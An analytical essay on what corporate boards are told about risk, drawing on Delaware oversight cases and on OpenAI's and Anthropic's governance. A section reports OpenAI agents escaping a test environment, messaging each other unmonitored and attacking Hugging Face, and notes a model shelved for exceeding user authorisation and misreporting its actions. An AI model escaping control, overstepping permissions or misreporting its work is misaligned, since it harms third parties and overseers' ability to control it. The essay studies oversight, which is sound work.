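Equifax's chief executive, Mark Begor, who joined after the breach, objected to the Senate findings. The Hill's *Senate panel accuses Equifax of neglecting cybersecurity ahead of 2017 breach* quotes his reply that a breach does not mean the company "failed to take cybersecurity seriously". Begor had an obvious interest in making this argument, but he is right that a breach alone does not prove neglect, since well-run companies get hacked too.

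Knowing an outcome makes it look more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they had not known it. An investigator who reads an old audit report after a breach also knows the outcome, and may overestimate how predictable the breach was.

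The 8,500 flaws in Equifax's audit did not include the one the hackers used, which nobody disclosed until March 2017, two years after the auditors had finished. The audit showed that Equifax was bad at patching and would probably be slow to fix the next serious flaw. This was a valuable warning, but a much less specific one than it seems in hindsight. The $6.2 billion loss at JPMorgan may likewise make the bank's 330 breaches look more damning than they were. To judge them, a reader needs to know how many breaches the office recorded in years when it lost nothing.

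Inquiries can also mislead because they are held only after failures. Suppose that 800 out of 1,000 organisations have a red cyber rating that they do nothing about, and that a serious attack hits 2% of the 1,000, regardless of rating. Of the 20 organisations attacked, about 16 will have ignored a red rating. Somebody who read all 20 inquiry reports would conclude that ignoring a red rating leads to disaster, although in this example it makes no difference. Testing whether ignored ratings matter would also require examining the 980 organisations that avoided a serious attack.

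The Basel ratings come closest to supplying the missing comparison, because they cover large banks whether or not they got into trouble. If 29 of 31 banks fell short of the principles and most of them are still in business, imperfect risk reporting is common and usually survivable. It can still do harm, though perhaps only when it hides a large and growing risk, as it did at JPMorgan.

These objections apply less to facts that investigators took from documents written before the outcome was known. Two models produced figures of $132 million and $66 million for the same positions, and the HSE scored its cyber risk at 16 while nobody was in charge of cybersecurity. These facts establish that a report can reach the top of an organisation without the information that mattered. The claim that directors would have acted on a better report is much weaker, because it concerns something that did not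 happen. Silicon Valley Bank had been over its limit for years, which is a reason to doubt that a more accurate figure would have been enough.

Errors in AI risk estimates are also harder to detect than the banks' mistakes, which came to light quickly. A VaR model makes a prediction every day, and if losses exceed its 95% figure on 40 days a year instead of the expected 12 or 13, the figure is plainly wrong. A developer that estimates the chance of a catastrophe has no such daily check and may use a bad estimate for years. Holding an inquiry after a failure is also a poor way to learn about harms of that size.

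A regulator could collect better evidence without waiting for a failure. Each year it could pick companies at random, take one risk from each board pack, and compare what the directors read about it with what the staff had written down. Nothing would have gone wrong at most of these companies, and inquiries lack such cases. Bank supervisors already have the access to do this. The outside auditors described in the White House accord could do the same at frontier AI companies, which are few enough that every one could be examined.

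## Court records of what directors were told

Shareholders can also obtain board papers after a company gets into serious trouble, and their lawsuits make parts of those papers public. The best-known cases come from Delaware, the US state where two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are registered, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). Companies registered there follow Delaware's rules on directors' duties wherever they do business.

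### The duty and the documents

In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, set out directors' duty of oversight in a case about Caremark, a healthcare company. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them about risks and legal compliance, and then to monitor it. They can be liable if they never tried to set one up, or if they consciously ignored its warnings, which lawyers call red flags. In either case they must have known they were failing in their duty, and carelessness is not enough. Allen called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

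When a company suffers a loss, its board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf must first persuade a judge that a majority of the directors could not decide this fairly, usually because those directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. The shareholders need specific facts to show this, before they have any right to question witnesses. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them inspect the company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The shareholders in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Slights, 2019), a case about a drug company, had obtained about 3,000 pages this way.

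At this early pleading stage, a judge takes the shareholders' specific allegations as true and draws reasonable inferences in their favour. The accounts below of Blue Bell, Clovis, Boeing and SolarWinds are therefore mostly allegation, though much of the material rests on minutes, slides and emails that the companies produced.

The companies also choose which documents to hand over, but they have a strong reason to include anything that makes the directors look attentive. Weil (2021), a law firm, quotes the Boeing judge's view that if the documents contain no evidence in the directors' favour, it is reasonable to infer that none exists. A court may therefore infer that a discussion missing from the minutes did not take place.

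This source of evidence may shrink. In February 2026 Bloomberg Law reported that Delaware's Supreme Court was considering whether a new law restricting shareholders' access to documents was constitutional. Legislators had passed the law partly because oversight suits were increasing.

### Blue Bell and the listeria reports

In 2015, three people died after eating ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, that contained listeria, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. According to VanHofwegen's case summary, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the central allegation was that managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but the board minutes that shareholder Jack Marchand obtained for that year did not mention them.

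In June 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed a lower court's dismissal of Marchand's suit in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019). Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019) lists the gaps the court identified: the board had no food safety committee, no process for bringing food safety concerns to directors and no schedule for discussing them. Managers had also given directors a one-sided picture.

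Blue Bell's directors received regular reports on the company's operations, and the company nominally complied with food safety regulations. Neither fact was enough to show that the board itself had a system for monitoring food safety (Gibson Dunn, 2019).

The Blue Bell case went to trial in February 2026. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers had reached trial in July 2025, according to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, but it settled for $190 million, so Blue Bell's became the first oversight trial to run to its end. Blue Bell's vice president of operations testified that the company had found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that the then chief executive stopped further testing and sold the products anyway (Kay, 2026, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*). If so, sending every test result to the board would have been only a partial safeguard,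 because an executive could still have stopped the tests.

The trial ended in late March. A few days later, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable because bad faith is hard to prove, although their testimony had raised questions about whether Blue Bell had a working reporting system.

### Clovis and the unconfirmed responses

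Clovis Oncology's board repeatedly received the company's most important number, but with the wrong definition. Clovis had no drugs on the market, and its prospects depended largely on a lung cancer drug called rociletinib. The main measure in the drug's trial was the response rate, the percentage of patients whose tumours shrank by a meaningful amount. Shareholders alleged that, under the trial's protocol, a response counted only if a later scan confirmed it. Clovis was also counting unconfirmed responses.

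Slights sets out what directors and the public heard:

| Date | What the board saw | What the company told the public |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 58%, expected to improve with patients' "second and third scans" | 58% |
| Autumn 2014 | 63%, next to a confirmed 70% for a rival drug | 67% |
| April 2015 | 37.1% to 53.3%, depending on the group of patients | 59% |
| October to November 2015 | 46%, labelled "(Unconf + Conf)" | 60% |

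On 16 November 2015 Clovis announced that the confirmed rate was as low as 28% to 34%. Its share price fell 70%, and the company later withdrew its application to sell the drug.

Some slides were labelled correctly. One marked the response rate "Unconfirmed", and another showed the 46% beside the rival's figure, which was labelled "Confirmed". A careful director could have noticed that the two figures were not comparable.

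Directors who noticed the label would not have learned from it how much it mattered. One board report stated that 80% of unconfirmed responses later became confirmed. At that rate, even if every response in the original 58% had been unconfirmed, the confirmed rate would have been about 46%, well above the rate Clovis eventually announced. A slide showing the confirmed rate beside the mixed one would have given directors a more accurate figure without any calculation. According to a later settlement with the US markets regulator, the confirmed rate was only 40% when Clovis was presenting a figure of about 60% in 2014.

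In October 2019 Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights allowed the oversight claim to proceed. He doubted that the shareholders could prove the board had no reporting system, since a committee oversaw compliance and directors reviewed the trial at every meeting. But he found that they had adequately alleged that the directors ignored red flags. The directors replied that the drug regulator accepted unconfirmed responses in interim results, and Slights left that dispute for later. He also warned that the shareholders might struggle to show that poor oversight caused the loss, because the drug may not have worked.

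One director on this board was a Harvard medical professor who had led clinical trials, and several others had run or financed healthcare companies. Many directors say in surveys that their boards need more AI skills, but if the allegations are right, even skilled directors can leave a doubtful definition unchallenged.

AI test results depend just as much on what counts as a success. The insurer's testers found that 1.5% of hostile emails worked. If each email independently has that chance of working, an attacker who sends ten has a 14% chance of at least one success, and an attacker who sends 100 has a 78% chance. A supplier could call any of these figures the "attack success rate". A board comparing one supplier's 1.5% per email with another's 14% per ten emails would probably prefer the first, although the two products could be equally safe.

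### What Boeing's risk process left out

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) describes an annual process that collected risks from every Boeing business unit. The board's audit committee reviewed the top risks and reported them to the full board, and internal auditors used the same list to plan their work. Directors also received a monthly business summary and dashboard from the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg.

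According to the shareholders, who had the board's papers, everything Boeing's directors were told concentrated on production and finance. No board committee was responsible for aeroplane safety. The audit committee did not discuss the safety of the 737 MAX between its development and its grounding in 2019. Employees could take safety concerns to a Safety Review Board, but this was a group of middle managers with no link to the directors.

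Sending the engineers' ratings to the board might not have been enough. Boeing's internal analysis found that an MCAS failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. But it assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, and so concluded that a hazardous event was almost inconceivable. Such an event would have appeared in the lowest likelihood band of a risk matrix, and directors could have questioned the four-second assumption only if they had seen it.

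After the first 737 MAX crash, the US aviation regulator estimated that the fleet would average one fatal MCAS crash every two to three years unless Boeing corrected the software, and Boeing's own assessment agreed. Any director could have understood that figure, but Muilenburg, the chief executive, instead told the board, "We believe the 737 MAX fleet is safe." The directors first convened almost four weeks after the crash, on an optional call with no minutes. At their two-day meeting in December, they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. They depended heavily on what Muilenburg chose to tell them, a problem that OpenAI's former directors have also described.

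In March 2019, after the second crash, Muilenburg added "safety metrics" to the monthly report. These counted lost workdays, injuries and near misses, which measure workplace safety. A director could have read them and believed the board was monitoring aircraft safety. A chart of "AI safety incidents" could mislead in the same way if it counted only offensive chatbot replies.

In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the claim against the directors to proceed, finding that the shareholders had adequately alleged both a missing reporting system and ignored red flags. The case then settled for $237.5 million, as JD Supra reports, so no trial tested the allegations. According to Zurn's account, Muilenburg eventually acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet soon after the first crash. He had an interest in blaming the information, but if he was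 right, better reporting might have prevented the second crash.

### SolarWinds and the first suits about AI

Detailed safety laws cover food, drugs and aircraft, and this helped the shareholders. Slights noted that Delaware courts are more willing to hold directors liable for failing to monitor compliance with the law than for misjudging an ordinary business risk. Cybersecurity has been harder to treat as a matter of legal compliance.

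In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update that SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, sent to as many as 18,000 customers. Shareholders sued the directors in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*. They alleged that two board committees were responsible for cyber risk, that one received a briefing in February 2019, and that neither reported to the full board on the subject before the attack came to light in December 2020. In September 2022 Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock took these allegations as true but dismissed the case. He reasoned that the company had a reporting system, though it may have been a poor one, and that the shareholders had not shown that the directors broke the law or acted in bad faith. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

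The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, then sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It alleged that they had misled investors by describing the company's security as much better than staff knew it to be. A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but let claims about a security statement on the company's website continue. The regulator dropped the remaining claims in November 2025, before any trial. The case concerned what investors were told, so it left open how much of the staff's knowledge should have reached the board.

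AI risk at many companies probably resembles the risk in SolarWinds more than the risk in Blue Bell, because few detailed safety rules apply to it. That would make oversight suits hard to win, though a judge might be stricter with a frontier AI company, whose main product is the source of the risk.

By May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Shareholders have started to sue, however. In April, The D&O Diary (2026) described a recent suit against the board of Adobe, the software company, which alleges that directors knowingly allowed it to train AI tools on other people's copyrighted material. The case may reveal something about the directors' reports if the board papers become public, but the claim does not seem to depend on directors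 having lacked information.

### Papers written for a judge

Lawyers have told boards to keep better records. After the Blue Bell ruling, Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) stressed documenting directors' deliberations well enough to show that the directors had met their duty. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) suggests that, for litigation, the most important lesson may be to document oversight in a form the company can give shareholders. The advice is sensible, and neither article recommends vagueness, but a board paper can prove that directors discussed a risk while containing little information about it.

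Suppose the insurer's minutes read: "The committee received an update on AI risk, asked questions and noted management's responses." That entry would help defeat a claim that the board had no reporting system, and it contains no warning that directors could later be accused of ignoring. A paper stating that three of 200 hostile emails had worked, and that nobody knew how often the clerk caught a bad refund, would be far more useful, but also more awkward in court if the board approved the launch and the customer file leaked.

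Frank emails carry a similar risk. In emails after the second 737 MAX crash, Boeing director Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality and recalled that at Medtronic, a medical device company, every board meeting had begun with product safety. Zurn treated these emails as direct evidence that Boeing's directors knew they should have had a system for receiving safety information. Collins was asking for the kind of reporting the law requires, but because his request became evidence against the board, a cautious lawyer might advise other directors to raise such concerns by phone.

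No comparison of board papers from before and after these rulings seems to have been published, so nobody knows how much the rulings have changed what managers write. The law also discourages vagueness to some extent. In both the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, the judges held it against the board that directors had received mainly favourable information. A warning on file does limited damage if the directors responded to it. Bloomberg Law notes that the Delaware court ultimately dismissed a case over sexual harassment at McDonald's because the board had tried to fix the problem. A director is therefore probably safest having received the bad news and acted on it, but the manager writing the paper may be reluctant to report bad news about his or her own work.

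Supporters of the duty can reply that without the threat of liability, some boards would get no reports on their main dangers. Boeing is again the obvious example. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision Reaffirming That Caremark Liability Turns on* (2026) describes how Boeing overhauled its safety oversight after the crashes and created an aerospace safety committee of the board. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing plane in flight, and shareholders sued again, alleging that the board had ignored dozens of red flags. The court dismissed the suit in August 2026. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) reports that the judge found robust reporting mechanisms this time.

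Boeing is a weaker example than it seems, because its board created its safety committee in August 2019, three months before shareholders filed the first complaint in the suit. By then, two crashes, a grounded fleet and a criminal investigation would probably have been enough to prompt the change. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) points out that insurers have often paid, so directors' personal exposure is also smaller than the settlements suggest. The threat of a lawsuit may do more good at companies that have not yet had a disaster. Their lawyers can read the list of what Blue Bell lacked and recommend a committee and a regular agenda item, both of which require few resources.

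A board can have a committee and an agenda item and still receive uninformative reports. The duty requires a good-faith effort, so a board that received "AI and automation: amber, stable" every quarter could probably show that it had a reporting system.

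## What frontier AI companies report to their boards

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The public record of what information those directors had lacked comes mainly from their own accounts and the company's replies.

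### What the directors had not heard

Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it from Twitter. She also said that Altman had more than once given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

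The complaint about ChatGPT is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI released it as a research preview and did not expect it to become famous, so an executive could honestly have thought it too minor to report to the board. But risks at other companies probably go unreported to boards in much the same way, because a manager decides they are too small to mention. The complaint about safety processes is more serious, because a director who has been given wrong information about a process has no reason to ask about it, while one who knows nothing about it still can.

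Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair after the crisis, replied for the company by pointing to an independent review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that concerns about product safety had not prompted the dismissal. According to Stokel-Walker, the review attributed it to a breakdown in trust. That is compatible with Toner's account, which described what the directors had known before they dismissed Altman, since a board may well lose trust in a chief executive because it can't rely on his reports. However, Toner was defending a decision that had failed, and OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot settle how much the board was told.

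### Evidence given under oath

In May 2026, Zico Kolter testified about OpenAI's current board at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, a suit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk over the company's turn towards profit. Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety decisions on model releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes his testimony from the transcript. He said the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay" of models twice. Many other times, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed releases. He added that the committee had met no pushback.

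This is probably the best public evidence that directors of a frontier AI company read what they receive and act on it. The requests for data are as informative as the formal delays, because they suggest that the committee found the first set of papers inadequate.

OpenAI has not disclosed which models it delayed, for how long or why, and it is unclear how many the committee had reviewed, so it is hard to judge how demanding the committee is. Two formal delays in five reviews would suggest a strict committee, while two in fifty could mean that most of the models were safe or that the papers rarely gave directors a reason to worry. The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, because executives may have respected the committee or found its requests easy to grant.

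Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company it controls, testified that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. Not For Private Gain objects that this description ignores the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. Taylor may have meant only that the company's engineers do the safety work, as they do everywhere else. Even so, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and, without technical staff of its own, depends on the company it oversees for nearly every test result.

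### What OpenAI's committee can see and stop

The committee's present powers rest on commitments that OpenAI made in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the change in return for the commitments, which the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out.

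Under the memorandum, the committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. The chair must also receive everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any other information they are given about AI safety and security. This clause covers only what the directors receive, so if executives don't tell them about a failed test, it does not entitle the chair to see the results.

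A different clause would be more useful to a director who suspected something was missing. It requires the company to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its employees, research and models without charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The committee could presumably use this to have an engineer rerun an evaluation, but its members would first have to know which evaluation to ask for. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee, whose members all work part-time, has dedicated staff to help with that.

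The memorandum also gives the committee two powers over releases. The committee has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and it can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. If a model needs the committee's approval, poorly informed directors can withhold approval until they learn more, but if the committee can only halt releases, the model goes out unless a member knows enough to object.

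Kolter's reference to a "final review" suggests that the committee looks at models before release, which fits a right of approval. However, OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines this right. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the company's rules for deciding when a model is safe to release. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a designated substitute decides. Not For Private Gain notes that the framework, which dates from April 2025, does not mention the committee's power to stop a deployment.

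Until September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Critics see a conflict of interest, because the same people have to oversee the company and want it to prosper. But the overlap helps the nonprofit's directors stay informed, since the company's directors receive its papers anyway. Directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board have the least stake in the company's success, and they need a special clause to see those papers.

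The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave OpenAI a year to have at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined in September 2026. He serves on the committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He presented the figures as rough beliefs, without a model behind them.

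Few directors publish a number for the worst risk they oversee, but Christiano has. On the insurer's matrix, an event with a 4% chance a year would score 2 for likelihood, if that band covers events between once in ten years and once in a century. Multiplied by the maximum impact score of 5, that gives 10, which is rated amber. A director who believed Christiano's estimate could therefore see "amber" on their matrix, and one who thought the risk a hundred times smaller could see "green", without either learning the other's estimate.

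### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether the model stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported its actions.

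There seems to be no public account of the committee's part in this decision. It may have demanded the delay, agreed to it or heard about it afterwards. Kolter had testified four months earlier, so the two delays he mentioned cannot include this one.

The case is therefore evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but it provides little evidence about OpenAI's board. The committee's apparent silence doesn't show that it lacked influence, because managers who expect a committee to refuse a model have a reason to withdraw it first, which would leave little record of the committee's influence. But the committee would also have been silent if nobody had consulted it.

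### Ten weeks before the Hugging Face disclosure

An incident earlier that summer is more troubling, because the warnings built up over weeks. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain gives these dates, mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures and researchers:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
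|---|---|
| 12 May | AI agents that should have been isolated start to exchange messages; a team notices some of this in May but does not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to an evaluation and advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations after a repair |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that somebody has attacked it |
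| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind it. The company's software for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on these evaluations.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, which is a reasonable role but one that begins only after the attack. Ten weeks passed between the first messages and OpenAI's disclosure. A board that met quarterly could have had no scheduled meeting in that time, in which case even a perfect board pack would not have helped.

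The decision on 27 June looks like the important one. The responders who let the evaluation continue may have had good reasons at the time, and hindsight makes the warning seem clearer than it was. But whether directors were told seems to have depended on staff first recognising that the matter was serious, which they had failed to do in May. A fixed trigger would avoid relying on that judgement. OpenAI could, for example, require staff to tell the committee's chair within a day whenever a model under test gains access it should not have. Directors would get some false alarms, and the chair would need enough expertise to tell which reports mattered.

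### Anthropic's board reads the report after the decision

Anthropic has published more detail about what its directors receive. The rules are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The central document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

The company's experts draft the report. Other staff then review it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The draft and this feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with any development or release plans that depend on it. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust,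 the body of trustees that elects a majority of the board.

Sending the feedback is a good rule that the insurer could copy. Under that rule, the engineer's objection to the estimate of hostile emails should have reached the insurer's directors. The full report also goes to at least 200 employees, so many people could notice if it left out something important.

Directors usually receive the report after executives have approved it, and the policy does not require the company to wait for their reaction before acting. Earlier versions had the company share its reports on a model with the board and the trust before releasing it. Under the current wording, executives need only share their decision "promptly". A director who found a mistake could still object, but might be asking the company to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

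The report can also be out of date. It need only cover the company's models up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later, when the latest information in the previous one would be about seven months old. Anthropic promises to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also promises to brief the trust regularly, but the policy includes no such promise for the board.

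Directors can intervene even if the safety policy has no clause authorizing it, because they can replace the chief executive. But when a company only notifies its board instead of asking for approval, the part-time directors have to find any problem and raise it themselves.

### When Anthropic's board must approve

The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds, given that rival models already exist. Suppose rivals' models already give attackers a 1.9% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and a new model would raise it to 2%. An executive could defend the release by saying it adds only 0.1 percentage points, even though 2% is far too high.

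This is a sensible place to require approval. Every company can make the same argument about the others, so an industry could reach a very dangerous level of risk in steps that each looked small. Directors who had no part in developing the product are better placed than its developers to refuse approval.

It is hard to decide when the rule applies. Anthropic must include extra analysis of its competitors if it considers the industry's overall risk high and relies "partly" on the comparison. It needs the board's approval only if the comparison plays a major role. The policy doesn't say who decides whether a role is major, so the judgement presumably falls first to the two executives who would otherwise make the final decision. They could honestly conclude that the comparison was only one consideration among several. A director could check this by asking whether the executives would still have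 approved the release if no rival had a similar model.

### Reports that staff can make

Anthropic's directors also receive information that originates with staff rather than the chief executive. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and the board gets a quarterly update on these reports, including any that the company could not substantiate. The company must promptly tell the board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. At least one director must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

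Including unsubstantiated reports makes the update more informative. A director could learn more from three similar but unproved complaints from different teams than from one confirmed breach of a paperwork rule. But "update" is vague, so a table showing "four reports, none substantiated" would satisfy the policy as written without showing directors whether the four had anything in common.

An independent party also reviews roughly once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Under the policy, this review covers compliance but not "substantive outcomes", so a clean result would show that the board received its papers, but not that they were accurate. External reviewers assess the substance of Risk Reports, and Anthropic chooses them after consulting the board and with the trust's approval. The trust can also request such a review. Otherwise, a full external review is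 required only when a report covers models that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information.

Even then, directors may have to decide before the outside reviewers have commented. The reviewers receive the Risk Report up to a week after the board and trust do, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to work towards finishing the outside review first. Until it does, directors will have the staff's criticism when they first read the report, but could wait more than five weeks for the reviewers' comments.

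### The trust and the founders

Anthropic set up the trust because the law on public benefit corporations, as the company explained at the time, allows directors to balance the public's interests against shareholders' but does not make them accountable to the public. The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and can appoint and remove four of its seven directors.

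According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, a company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the other directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, approves Risk Reports and sits on the board that receives them. His sister Daniela, the company's president, chairs that board.

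The founders' votes also make Anthropic a "controlled company" under the rules of the Nasdaq stock exchange. Nasdaq does not require such companies to have a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations. They must still have an independent audit committee, but no exchange rule requires a committee on AI safety. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed about the prospectus, had seen no explicit requirement that the company defer to its board on whether to release a dangerous model.

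Whether the trust would notice a bad Risk Report depends on who its members are. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined it in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A physicist should understand confidence intervals but may not know which tests the engineers forgot to run. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Frazier calls choosing five people for such consequential decisions a gamble on their character.

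The table lists separately what each company's overseers are entitled to receive, what they can block, and what they are publicly known to have done.

| Body | What it must receive | What it can approve or stop | Known use of its powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Its chair gets what the company's directors regularly get, and safety information shared with them | Can halt releases; has an approval right whose terms are not public | Two formal delays, and others caused by requests for data |
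| Anthropic's board | Risk Reports, decisions and staff feedback, after executives approve them; quarterly updates on possible breaches | Risk Reports that depend heavily on comparison with rivals; changes to the policy | Policy changes: five new versions took effect between February and July 2026 |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same Risk Reports, decisions and feedback; regular briefings | The same Risk Reports; the choice of external reviewers; elects most directors | Appointed directors, including Vas Narasimhan |

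The entry for Anthropic's board assumes that the board approved the five versions, as the policy requires. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, it pointed to his experience of getting more than 35 medicines approved in a heavily regulated industry. That experience is relevant for a director who has to read safety evidence. The appointment shows that the trust uses its power to choose directors, but not that those directors have ever changed a decision about a model.

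The last column has more evidence about OpenAI largely because the company was sued. Without the trial, the public might never have learned of the two delays. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little. Anthropic's directors may have questioned every Risk Report they received without anyone outside the company knowing.

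### Twelve companies' promises compared

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks that twelve AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. In these policies, the companies promise how they will manage catastrophic risks. Each framework was scored on 65 criteria adapted from the risk management framework of Campos and colleagues. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%.

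Board oversight is part of risk governance, along with decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency. The median governance score was 20%, while a company that matched the best company on each governance criterion would have scored 75%. This gap was the largest among the study's four areas, which suggests that low scores owe less to missing science in governance than in risk analysis, since a company can document who reports to the board, and when, without solving a research problem.

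Some of the other governance practices scored also affect what directors hear. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without detail. Stelling and colleagues also found that many frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto, and use phrases such as "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development.

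The scores have limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They measure what companies wrote, so a company with a terse framework would score badly even if its board committee was excellent, and one with detailed promises would score well even if it broke them. Scoring also involves judgement, and some of the researchers helped to write the standard they applied. A different standard might produce a different ranking. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they scored, so the 34% does not apply to its current rules, which give directors more to read.

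### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 would give boards a more direct source of information. Its fourth layer is an independent board committee that must oversee the teams running the company's safety controls, receive reports from those teams and from the auditors, and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

Under the accord, directors would hear directly from the team running a control and from someone who had tested whether it worked, and could compare their answers. This would close a gap that did serious damage at Boeing and Equifax. Boeing's middle managers had a safety review board with no link to the directors, and Equifax's auditors found a backlog that nobody rechecked. The duty to follow up on fixes would also give the committee a reason to ask about old findings.

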